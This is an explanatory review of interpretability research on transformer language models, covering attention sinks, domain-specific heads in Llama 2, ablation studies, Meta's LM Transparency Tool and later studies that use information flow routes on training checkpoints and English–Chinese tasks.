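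Later studies find sinks in many newer models, though not always in the same form. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that attention sinks appeared together with extreme values at the beginning-of-sequence token in the middle layers. The study proposes that models mix information broadly in the early layers, mix little in the middle layers and refine the result in the late layers. This roughly fits the busy lower layers and the important last feed-forward block in Llama 2-7B, although the measurements were different.

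According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models show massive activations only if the text begins with the marker. Gemma 3 models show them either way, but the activations are much smaller without the marker. A comparison of importances across models should therefore state whether each prompt included it.

The closest parallel to the full stop is in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families. It describes tokens that become sinks partway through the network, when feed-forward blocks in the middle layers give them vectors pointing in the same direction as the main sink's. These secondary sinks attract less attention than the main one, and how many layers they last depends on the length of their vectors. Qwen3-14B has six levels of them. If their vectors dominate the residual stream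 in the same way, information flow routes in such a model could show long stretches of residual edges that begin and end at different layers for different tokens.

Sinks can also exist without huge values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model similar to Llama. In the standard version, the largest activation reached 3,818. Adding a second normalization step after each block reduced it to 520, but their measure of sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. In the second model, a sink's vector would make other contributions look less small by comparison, so a token could attract a lot of attention without producing the near-empty graphs of Llama 2-7B.

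Some recent designs are meant to remove the sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned parameter that could receive a head's unused attention. The parameter absorbed most of that attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final model doesn't include the parameter. Gates that can reduce a head's output work better. Both the sinks and the huge values disappeared when Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a gate that depended on the current vector and controlled each head separately.

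*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a larger change in Kimi K3. Only 24 of the model's 93 layers use attention that compares a token with all earlier ones, and the other 69 summarize the earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. The model also replaces the running sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting of earlier block outputs. Ferrando and Voita's graph assumes a plain running sum, so applying their method to Kimi K3 would require new edges for the weighted outputs. It would also require a new way to divide the fixed-size state among source tokens.

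## Llama 2 on code, other languages and arithmetic

Previous-token heads and subword-merging heads are active throughout ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita also looked for heads in Llama 2-7B that contribute mainly to one kind of text. They measured the average importance of every head and feed-forward block on 1,000 sentences from each of these domains:

- ordinary web text from C4
- English, Russian, Italian and Spanish text from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark that has the same sentences in many languages
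- source code from CodeParrot, a dataset drawn from GitHub
- addition and subtraction prompts that Stolfo and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study of arithmetic

The plots include every head for C4, but only heads with an average importance above 0.015 for the other domains. This cutoff determines which heads appear in a plot, whereas the route threshold τ applies to a single sub-edge in a single prediction.

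A head that reads a little from many tokens can therefore appear in the plot even if none of its sub-edges exceeds τ. Conversely, a head that takes 0.10 from one token at every tenth position, and nothing elsewhere, averages 0.010. It is missing from the plot, although it would easily pass τ at the positions where it is active.

### Different heads for different domains

Some heads with low scores on C4 are important for addition. Ferrando and Voita made a stronger claim in the preprint, that the heads most important for addition are among the lowest-scoring on C4. Different heads also matter for code, non-English text and addition. Ferrando and Voita conclude that the model's components are "largely specialized".

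Addition and subtraction share most of their important heads, but several heads appear in the plot for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita suggest these heads might be responsible for the model's "reasoning" and not just for processing a domain, and leave this to future work. The display cutoff may exaggerate the difference, since a head just above it on addition and just below it on subtraction would look specific to addition.

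The preprint reports heads that are active on non-English text in general, but none dedicated to Russian, Italian or Spanish. It suggests that Llama 2's training data probably contained too little text in each language for dedicated heads to develop. The published version omits both the finding and the explanation.

The importance of feed-forward blocks also differs between domains. The last feed-forward block is much less important for non-English text than for the other domains, and in some layers the block's importance falls to zero on addition and subtraction. A score of zero could mean that the block adds almost nothing to the residual stream, or that it mostly cancels what is already there.

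In either case, the block could still matter to the answer, because the answer can depend on a few neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied the original Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2-7B. For each one-digit addition or subtraction, they identified the 99 most important feed-forward neurons. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy by 100%, while disabling all the others in the top 15 layers, about 165,000, reduced it by only 3.9%.

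### Reading what a head writes

A head that is active on code might still write something unrelated to code. Ferrando and Voita therefore examined the matrix Wₒᵥ, which turns a source token's vector into what the head writes. They factorized it by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. For a normalized input vector x, the result is

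xWₒᵥ = (x·u₁)σ₁v₁ + (x·u₂)σ₂v₂ + …

Each u is a direction the head reads, the matching v is a direction it writes, and σ is the strength of the connection. The dot product x·u measures how much of the input lies along u.

For example, suppose a head turns (1, 0) into (0, 3) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). Its strongest part reads the first input coordinate and writes three times that value into the second output coordinate. Its other part copies the second input coordinate into the first output coordinate. An input of (2, 5) therefore gives (5, 6).

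A head in Llama 2-7B has up to 128 such parts. To interpret a part, Ferrando and Voita multiplied v by the matrix that converts final vectors into logits, then listed the tokens with the highest scores. This method uses only the model's weights, so its evidence is separate from the head's activity on text. The table lists some of these tokens for three heads, with the parts numbered by strength.

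| Head | Part | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 (code) | 4 | "return", "Returns", "returning", "returned" |
| | 6 | "function", "functions", "junit", "cursor", "API" |
| Layer 17, head 25 (code) | 1 | "userId", "groupId", "filename", "className" |
| | 2 | "iOS", "Xcode", "Apple", "iPhone" |
| | 3 | "java", "JVM", "Servlet", "scala" |
| | 6 | "android", "Android", "apk", "kt" |
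| Layer 23, head 6 (non-English) | 1 | "ры", "ды", "号", "会", "と" |
| | 2 | "immagini", "rappres", "tout", "pour" |

Layer 17, head 25 is the strongest candidate for a code head, because all four of its lists concern programming or technology. The evidence for layer 19, head 17 is more ambiguous. "Return" is a common command in code, but "returning" and "returned" are ordinary English, so this part of the head may just promote forms of one word.

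The non-English head fits the preprint's finding that no head is specific to one language. One part of the head promotes pieces of Russian words along with Chinese and Japanese characters, while the other promotes Italian and French. The head could still use different parts for different languages, and its total importance would not show this.

Ferrando and Voita also classify head 17 in layer 13 as non-English, but the label fits it less well. Its top tokens include "Sydney", "Queensland", "Australian" and the pound sign, which relate more to places and currencies than to the language of the text.

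The token lists also don't show whether the head raises or lowers those tokens' scores. In the earlier example, an input of (−2, 5) gives (5, −6), so the strongest part now writes in the opposite direction. If the original direction stood for "return", the head would make "return" less likely. A researcher would have to run the model on text and check the sign of x·u to find out which happens. Later layers can also change what a head in layer 17 or 19 writes before it affects the prediction.

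The table covers a few parts of selected heads, and Ferrando and Voita don't show the same lists for heads without a specialty. The paper cites a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black, "The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable", whose title suggests that many heads might produce lists with a recognizable topic. If so, a readable list is only weak evidence that a head belongs to one domain.

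*Head Pursuit* (2025) also interprets heads from what they write, and then intervenes on them. It scores heads by how well they align with interpretable directions from a fixed dictionary, and finds that they often specialize in narrow topics, such as colours or numbers. Negating the heads selected for a topic worsened performance on related tasks, and strengthening them made the model produce more content related to that topic. These results support the idea that what a head writes can indicate its function, but the paper didn't test the heads in the table.

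### Activity can reflect the format

A head can be more active in one domain simply because that domain contains more of the tokens it responds to. Suppose a head supplies 0.08 of the vector at every number and 0.001 elsewhere. If numbers make up 2% of the tokens in C4 and 40% in the addition prompts, the head's average importance is about 0.003 on C4 and 0.033 on addition. It would look specialized for addition, although it would respond the same way to numbers in dates and prices.

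Comparing languages raises a similar problem. FLORES-200 has the same sentences in each language, so differences in topic can't explain the results. But Llama 2's tokenizer usually splits Russian and Italian words into more pieces than English ones, so heads that respond to later subwords are active more often in those languages. Code has its own spacing, punctuation and variable names, and a head that tracks any of these would be more active on code even if it played no part in working out what the program does.

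Comparing addition with subtraction is a fairer test if the two sets of prompts have similar wording. One could test the broader claim about arithmetic with prompts that contain numbers but no calculation.

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) made prompts of this kind for Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. They changed "42 plus 34 is equal to" to "42 nothing 34 is equal to", which keeps the numbers and the sentence structure but removes the calculation. They then used path patching to measure how much each component affected the logit of the right answer.

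Fewer than 5% of the heads had a significant effect, and these attended mostly to the numbers and the operator. Disabling them together with the important feed-forward blocks reduced accuracy by about 70%. Llama 2 therefore has components that matter for calculation, not just for prompts that contain numbers. But Zhang and colleagues don't compare their heads with those in Ferrando and Voita's plots, and the 70% figure combines the effects of the heads and the feed-forward blocks.

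*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests the same point across formats by looking in the later layers for feed-forward neurons that a model uses for a calculation whether it is written as symbols, as code or as a word problem. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and disabling the other neurons in those layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Disabling only the shared neurons made performance fall quickly. Some arithmetic components therefore don't depend on format, but this evidence is limited to neurons because the experiment left the attention heads intact.

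### Disabling arithmetic heads

Ferrando and Voita did not remove any heads, so their results can't show whether the model needs the heads that are active on arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou tested this on the original Llama-7B by disabling each of its 1,024 heads in turn and measuring accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems, written with both numerals and number words. For 976 of the heads, average accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. It fell by 10 points or more for only three heads.

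The table shows accuracy, in percent, after disabling four of the most important heads.

| Disabled head | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

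This broadly agrees with what Ferrando and Voita found. The head in layer 17 matters for both addition and subtraction. The one in layer 16 matters more for subtraction, though disabling it also lowers the addition score by 5 points. These results come from a different model, so the head numbers don't correspond to those in Llama 2-7B.

Inside the feed-forward blocks, addition and subtraction overlap less. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) ranked the neurons in three middle layers separately for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Between 2% and 36% of the top 50 neurons for addition were also in the top 50 for subtraction, depending on the layer and the digit. Ferrando and Voita's comparison could not have detected this because it treats each feed-forward block as a single component.

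Work on Llama 3 gives another reason not to treat activity as evidence of use. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) removed the output of every attention block from a chosen layer upwards. The model could no longer add three-digit numbers when the removal started at layer 16 or lower, but its accuracy was essentially unchanged when the removal started at layer 17 or higher. By that point, the final position already contained all the necessary information from the other tokens. An upper-layer head could therefore have high importance on addition prompts without affecting the answer.

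Many heads in the middle layers are also dispensable. *All for One* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B kept more than 98% accuracy on arithmetic after losing 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, only a small fraction of its active heads should matter for the result.

These experiments don't measure how much damage the same removals do outside arithmetic, which a claim of specialization also requires. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that included addition, logic problems and science questions. For each task, they found a circuit of heads and whole feed-forward blocks, disabled it, and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from disabling the other tasks' circuits.

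A task's own circuit was hardly more important to it than the circuits for other tasks. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. With circuits built from individual neurons, the average difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

Some heads could still be specialized despite these results, because the whole-component circuits shared many feed-forward blocks, and disabling those blocks could hide what the heads do. Li and Subramani therefore also disabled only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Of Ferrando and Voita's three domains, arithmetic therefore has the best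 support for specialization, though the specialization is incomplete.

### Heads for one language

Later work challenges the preprint's claim that no heads are dedicated to one language. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, studied Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages, along with Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They used gradients to estimate how much disabling each head would worsen the model's predictions on Wikipedia text in a given language. They then disabled the top 2% of heads for that language, except those that were important for every language.

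In Aya, disabling the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1, where higher perplexity means worse predictions. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it only to 8.94. Across the three models, predictions in nearly every language worsened most when that language's own heads were disabled.

The heads also affected which language Mistral-7B wrote in. When it summarized Vietnamese articles, it tended to answer in English, and only 35% of its summaries were in Vietnamese. After Liu and colleagues disabled a small set of its English heads, all of the summaries were in Vietnamese.

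These results don't directly contradict the preprint, partly because the two studies use different models and different standards. Suppose disabling a head raises perplexity by 3 on Italian and by 2 on Spanish. Liu and colleagues could count it as an Italian head because the increase is largest on Italian. Ferrando and Voita would probably find it active on both languages and call it non-English rather than specific to Italian.

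Liu and colleagues also found heads that matter for every language. Disabling about 1% of Aya's heads lowered the average quality score of its summaries from 78.5 to 66.2, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 77.7. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence for retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from the prompt. Disabling 50 of them in Llama-3.1-8B reduced average accuracy on maths problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili from 60.7% to 13.1%, with sharp drops in all four languages. Disabling 50 random heads also reduced the average, to 42.0%.

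*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) reports that some heads in Aya affect only English, some only Hindi, and some both. Naufil disabled 384 heads one at a time and tested the model each time on 500 matching questions per language. This is weaker evidence because he doesn't check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. With so many heads, some would probably appear to affect only one language by luck.

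### The untested code heads

The closest test for code again involves neurons instead of heads. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for all the programming languages it examined. Disabling these neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the model's score for writing code to zero in all five languages tested.

Disabling the same number of random neurons also reduced the scores by 54% to 77%, so much of the damage may come simply from removing that many neurons. The scores measure only code, so the selected neurons could be just as necessary for ordinary prose.

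A researcher could easily test Ferrando and Voita's two code heads directly by disabling layer 19, head 17 and layer 17, head 25, then measuring how much worse Llama 2-7B predicts the next token in CodeParrot and in C4. Disabling other heads from the same layers would provide a baseline. If the two heads are specialized for code, disabling them should harm predictions on code much more than on web text, and the gap should be larger than for the other heads. Because heads can compensate for one another, it would be worth disabling the two together as well as separately.

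## The LM Transparency Tool

Ferrando and Voita identified their code and language heads from averages over 1,000 sentences. The LM Transparency Tool, an interactive program from Meta, shows which heads and other components contributed to a single prediction. Tufanov and three colleagues, including Ferrando and Voita, released it with a preprint in April 2024 and presented it that August at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

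Earlier tools such as Ecco and LM-Debugger could score input words, list the tokens a component promotes, or show what text activates a neuron. But users had to decide which components to examine, and a large model can have thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Tufanov and colleagues point out that many of these matter only in particular cases. The LM Transparency Tool therefore starts with the routes for one prediction and lets the user inspect the components in them.

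### One prompt in the tool

To see how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary and John sentence, a user selects the model, enters the prompt and runs it. The tool draws a column for each of the 14 tokens, with the layers stacked from bottom to top. Circles mark the nodes, two per layer. Purple squares mark feed-forward blocks and green lines mark attention edges. The tool draws only the blocks and edges that pass the threshold.

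Clicking the triangle at the top of a column shows the routes for the token predicted after that position. For example, the triangle above the final "to" shows the routes for the next word, which should be "Mary". The model predicts a next token at every position, so a single run provides all 14 graphs. In an example from DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the routes are wide at some positions and narrow at others. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because a fixed value is stricter at later positions.

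A menu lets the user raise the threshold to get a sparser graph or lower it to get a denser one. The user can then quickly check whether a connection only just passes the threshold.

If the graph contains an attention edge from "Mary" to the final "to", the user can click it to see which head contributed most to that connection. In layer 9, we might expect this to be head 9.6 or 9.9, since both are name movers. The tool also highlights the importance of the other heads at that step.

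Clicking a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most to that feed-forward block's output, a detail the graph doesn't show. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and the block multiplies that neuron's fixed vector by this number before adding the results together. A neuron's contribution therefore depends on the length of its vector as well as its activation, but some earlier tools ranked neurons by activation alone. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.4, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 1.5.

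### Attention maps and contribution maps

When the user selects a head, the tool shows an attention map and a contribution map. The attention map shows how the head distributes its attention weight over the source tokens at each position. The contribution map shows how much the head added from each source token, measured by the importance scores used to extract the routes. Attention weights at each position sum to 1, but contributions sum to the head's importance at that position, which is why contribution maps can be sparser than attention maps, according to Tufanov and colleagues.

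Here is an invented example for one head at two positions:

| Position | Map | From "When" | From "Mary" | From "John" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "store" | Attention | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| "store" | Contribution | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Final "to" | Attention | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Final "to" | Contribution | 0.004 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

The attention map has three large values, and the largest is at "store", where the head contributes almost nothing. The contribution map has only one large value, from "Mary" to the final "to".

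A head's contribution map is sparser than its attention map because the head's total contribution varies by position. Its attention weights sum to one at every position, but where the head contributes nothing, its row in the contribution map is empty. A smaller total that was the same at every position would leave the pattern unchanged. Within a row, attention sinks also fade because their value vectors are short, and any vector that the proximity formula scores as zero disappears.

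### Turning vectors into words

Clicking a circle lists the tokens that best match the vector at that node. The tool multiplies the vector by the output matrix, as the model does with its final vector, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. This technique is called the logit lens, after a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. Clicking upward through the circles above the final "to" shows where "Mary" first reaches the top of the list. A setting controls whether the tool applies the model's final normalization before the multiplication.

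These lists are less reliable in the lower layers of some models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, but Llama and Mistral models use separate input and output matrices. According to *InTraVisTo*, the early layers of such models are much easier to interpret with the input matrix. By default, that tool blends the two matrices according to depth, using three quarters input and one quarter output at layer 8 of 32. The LM Transparency Tool projects onto the output vocabulary at every layer, so if it gives a meaningless list for layer 3 of Llama 2, this may be because the output matrix doesn't suit that layer.

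The tool can apply the same multiplication to the vector that a block, head or neuron adds to the residual stream. The component promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Unlike Ferrando and Voita's token lists for Llama 2's code heads, the tool's lists show the direction of the effect, because they are computed from the vector the component adds on the actual prompt.

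Tufanov and colleagues show two examples from OPT-125m. In a sentence about a war that began in 1732, the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. This adds to Ferrando and Voita's greater-than experiment, which covered only attention heads, but it is just one prompt. In the other, neurons in the layer 5 feed-forward block suppress the current input token, as Voita and others had found.

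The token lists show only a component's direct effect on the scores. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small act through the name movers, so the lists may not show what these heads do.

### The software and its limits

The tool runs in a web browser. Its interface uses Streamlit, a Python library for web applications, with a custom component that draws the graph. Another library, TransformerLens, captures the model's internal values during the run, including the residual vectors, the output of each block, the attention weights, the part of each head's output that came from each source token, and the neuron activations. The tool computes token lists and importances within a layer only when the user clicks on something.

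Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, which the tool supports, the weights of a model that size take up 60 GB. The researchers designed the tool to run on a single machine and warn that it might not work with larger models that need more than one.

Longer prompts also need more memory, because the method splits each head's output by source token. Each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, so a 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of attending and source tokens. Llama 2-7B has 32 heads per layer and 4,096 coordinates per vector, so storing one vector for every head and pair takes about 660 million numbers per layer, or 1.3 GB at 16 bits each. Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples this.

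Researchers who want graphs for many sentences can call the tool from Python instead of using the interface. They load a model, run it on a sentence, and pass the model and a threshold to the function `build_full_graph`.

The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 by default. Users can add any other model that TransformerLens supports by putting its name in a configuration file, along with the location of the weights if the model is fine-tuned. Other models require new code to give the tool access to their internal values and, according to Meta's instructions, changes to the Streamlit app. The paper describes the tool as open-source, but the tool's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, permits only non-commercial use.

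### Suggested uses

Tufanov and colleagues say the tool can help researchers generate or validate hypotheses more quickly. They suggest four uses:

- finding components that amplify biases
- checking whether a model takes different routes for desired and undesired behaviour, for example in safety settings
- checking whether a model solves mathematical tasks by computation rather than memorization
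- inspecting the model's behaviour when it recalls facts or hallucinates

They offer these as possibilities. They did not run a user study, so the paper has no evidence on whether the tool helps people reach correct conclusions faster.

The tool seems better suited to generating hypotheses than to testing them, because it has no documented way to change an internal value and rerun the model. For example, a user might find an attention head that promotes "she" after "The nurse said that". The head might be amplifying a bias, but the user would need other software to disable it and see whether the prediction changes.

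Similarly, two sums might have different routes because the model memorized one and calculated the other, or because one prompt is longer or contains larger numbers.

### The demo and derivative tools

The easiest way to try the tool used to be Meta's online demo on Hugging Face, *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024). The demo was running in September 2025, but by November its page showed a build error. A mirror of the page still showed the error in May 2026. Users can install the tool locally instead.

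Meta's code repository had 1,237 stars on GitHub in May 2026, which indicates interest but not how many people use the software. Researchers still cite the tool. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures in automated interpretation, lists it among systems that show a model's overall behaviour rather than individual components.

*llmtt-experiments*, a publicly documented derivative by GitHub user harshitgupta27, adapts the code to run on Macs, including on their graphics processors, and adds support for Llama-3.2-1B. It also includes a notebook for building graphs without the interface and a script that turns programming problems into prompts.

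harshitgupta27 also adapted the tool for LayerSkip models, versions of Llama that Meta trained so that they can produce an answer before the last layer. This was harder than writing the new code that Tufanov and colleagues describe. The server kept calling the original TransformerLens code instead of the code for the new model, so one version of the adaptation uses a workaround and another tries to separate the two. The documentation doesn't report what the routes in these models look like.

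*InTraVisTo* draws a similar diagram but doesn't compute information flow routes. By default, it measures each block's share using Euclidean vector lengths and divides attention among the source tokens by the heads' average weights. However, it lets the user replace part of an internal vector with the vector of a chosen token and rerun the model.

In one example, Mistral-7B-Instruct had to write 13843234 backwards and produced 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position where the model wrongly wrote 3, the output of a feed-forward block near the top decoded to the correct digit, 8. Inserting the vector for "8" before the error put the 8 and 3 in the right order, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end.

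## Use by other researchers: training checkpoints and multilingual models

The LM Transparency Tool shows the routes for one prompt at a time. Other researchers have extracted routes for sets of prompts to study how a model changes during training and whether it handles two languages the same way.

### A model learning facts

Hakimi and colleagues studied how OLMo-7B acquires factual knowledge. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, like Llama 2-7B, and its developers published many snapshots from different points in training. The study used 40 snapshots, one every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, plus the finished model. The snapshots range from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, while the finished model was trained on more than 2.5 trillion. About two-thirds of the training came after the last of the 40 snapshots.

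The 160 facts cover ten relations, such as countries and their capitals or films and their directors. Each fact is a sentence like "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts for which the finished model gave the correct first token a probability above 75%, so the set excludes facts that the model learned early and later lost.

Accuracy reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for places, languages and sports, and after 293 billion for people's names. The relations for names also involve much rarer facts, whose subjects and answers appear about 2,000 times in the training data on average, compared with 92,000 times for the other relations.

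### Four roles for heads

For each version of the model, Hakimi and colleagues extracted the routes for every token in every sentence and recorded which heads and feed-forward blocks they contained. They then defined four roles:

- A *general* head appears in the routes for more than 10% of a sentence's tokens, averaged over all facts.
- An *entity* head does so when only the tokens of the subject and the answer count.
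- A *relation-answer* head appears for more than 10% of the answer tokens, averaged over the facts in one relation.
- A *fact-answer* head appears for more than 10% of the answer tokens in a single fact.

A head that qualifies for several roles takes the first in this order. Hakimi and colleagues call a head with no role "deactivated", although it still runs and may add vectors below the threshold. Feed-forward blocks have the same roles, with a cutoff of 90%.

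The paper uses θ both for these cutoffs and for the importance threshold (τ in Ferrando and Voita's paper), but gives no value for that threshold.

The names of the roles can be misleading. "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" has about seven tokens, so a head that appears only in the routes for "Ottawa" scores 1/7, or about 0.14. If it did the same in other sentences of that length, it would count as general, even though it was active only for answers.

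A head can also get the fact-answer role easily. Each relation has between 12 and 20 facts. If every answer were one token, a head that appeared for two of the 17 answers about film directors would score 0.12 and become a relation-answer head. A head that appeared for only one would become a fact-answer head, so a head can get this role by passing the importance threshold once.

### How the roles changed

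The number of heads with a role nearly quadrupled during training. Most of the counts below come from the paper, and those for entity heads and heads without a role were calculated by subtraction.

| Role | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| None | 911 | 601 |

At the first snapshot, 83% of the heads with a role were general, compared with 55% in the finished model. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on broadly useful heads and later adds specialized ones.

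They also calculated the probability that a head kept its role from one snapshot to the next, which was 95% for general heads, 72% for relation-answer heads and 48% for fact-answer heads. Of the fact-answer heads, 29% lost their role altogether and 21% became relation-answer heads. Switches were most common in the early and late layers and less common in layers 10 to 18, although facts about people caused more switching in layers 10 to 18 than other facts did.

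Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the model repurposes heads as it learns. Some of the role changes may instead come from heads whose importance is close to the threshold. Between steps 100,000 and 200,000, heads without a role became fact-answer heads 427 times, and fact-answer heads lost their role 402 times. We would expect similar counts if many heads kept crossing the threshold for one fact or another. A head with a 1% chance of passing the threshold for any given answer has an 80% chance of passing it for at least one of 160 answers.

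The roles also partly reflect how often a head appears. As a head appears more often, it tends to move from no role to fact-answer, then to relation-answer, then to general, so it may change role without changing function. Tracking each head's average importance from snapshot to snapshot would show whether the changes are gradual.

Hakimi and colleagues also cite as evidence of turnover that the fact-answer heads in the finished model and in the snapshot just before it had an overlap of only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). But that snapshot comes from step 200,000, when most of the training was still ahead, so the low overlap is weak evidence of how quickly heads change.

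The feed-forward blocks were steadier, and most were general from early on. Many became relation-answer blocks after about 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but blocks that specialized usually became general again later. Hakimi and colleagues saw almost no switches from the middle layers upwards. This stability is hard to interpret because whole feed-forward blocks pass an importance threshold easily.

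### Why they chose routes

Hakimi and colleagues chose information flow routes over patching mainly because they judged that patching would take too much computation for 40 snapshots of a model with 7 billion parameters. Their full analysis took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. Routes also needed little prompt design and avoided the problem of other components compensating for an intervention.

Hakimi and colleagues wanted to include Pythia, another family of models with many published checkpoints. They say they couldn't use routes on it because the attention and feed-forward blocks in each Pythia layer run in parallel. The obstacle seems to be the shape of the graph rather than the importance formula. A parallel layer's output is still the sum of the incoming vector and what the two blocks add to it, so a modified graph could score all these terms at one node.

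No second method confirmed the heads' roles. The accuracy figures are independent of the routes, but they show only when the model learned the facts. Hakimi and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph that faithfully reproduces a model's performance, but they call the routes circuits without testing whether they meet that definition. One could test the roles by disabling the 99 fact-answer heads in the finished model and checking whether accuracy falls on the corresponding facts but not on others.

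### One task in English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined information flow routes with interventions. They asked whether language models use the same components for the same grammatical task in English and Chinese, and different ones where the grammar differs.

| Task | Model | Routes | Path patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | BLOOM-560M (multilingual) | English and Chinese | English and Chinese |
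| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 Small (English) | Not used | English |
| Indirect object identification | CPM-distilled (Chinese) | Not used | Chinese |
| Past tense | Qwen2-0.5B (multilingual) | English and Chinese | English |

For BLOOM, Zhang and colleagues translated the templates and names into Chinese with ChatGPT and had native speakers check them. They extracted routes for 50 sentences in each language at τ = 0.03 and calculated every head's activation frequency. The frequencies in the two languages correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared the English sentences with an English past-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48.

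The control shows that much of the agreement doesn't depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many heads shared by the two English tasks were also active on the Chinese sentences, and suspected that these heads matter for many tasks. Ferrando and Voita had found such heads in GPT-2 Small and filtered them out by subtracting the frequencies for three-name prompts. Making the same subtraction in both languages before calculating the correlation would have isolated the task better.

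The correlation alone also can't show that a head has the same function in both languages. Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit in each language, then checked the heads with the tests Wang and colleagues devised for GPT-2 Small. The two circuits in BLOOM were nearly the same, with previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. Zhang and colleagues marked these heads on the plot of activation frequencies, but didn't count how many had high frequencies in both languages. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes mainly from patching, and the routes are consistent with it.

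The results for the two monolingual models come entirely from patching. GPT-2 Small and CPM-distilled have the same architecture and were trained on different languages, but they developed similar circuits. One difference was that GPT-2 Small had negative name movers, while CPM-distilled had a head that lowered the score of the repeated name. CPM-distilled was also worse at the task. It ranked the right name first in only 57.5% of sentences, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2 Small.

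### Past tense, which Chinese verbs don't mark

For the past-tense task, Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". Reversing the order gives a contrastive prompt, "Yesterday I walked. Now I also", which should continue with "walk". In Chinese, the verb has the same form in both sentences, so the two prompts have the same answer and patching between them would produce no difference to measure. Path patching therefore worked only in English, while information flow routes worked in both languages.

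The routes showed that English and Chinese shared some active heads in the early layers of Qwen2-0.5B, but almost no heads in layers 19 and 20 were often active in Chinese. Path patching on the English prompts independently showed that heads 19.4 and 19.5 had the greatest effect on the prediction. The results of the two methods match most clearly for head 19.4, which appeared often in the English routes but not in the Chinese ones.

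Zhang and colleagues then disabled both heads. The correct English past-tense verbs stayed at about the same rank among the model's predictions, but the present-tense forms rose by an average of 83 places. The heads therefore seem to suppress the present tense rather than supply the correct verb. In Chinese, the correct verb rose by about five places, so the Chinese task didn't depend on these heads.

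A different group of heads supplies the verb itself. Zhang and colleagues found heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 by measuring how strongly each head's output promoted the verbs. Disabling all three lowered the rank of the English past-tense verbs by an average of 142 places and the rank of the Chinese verbs by 202. Head 21.3 was often active in the routes for both languages.

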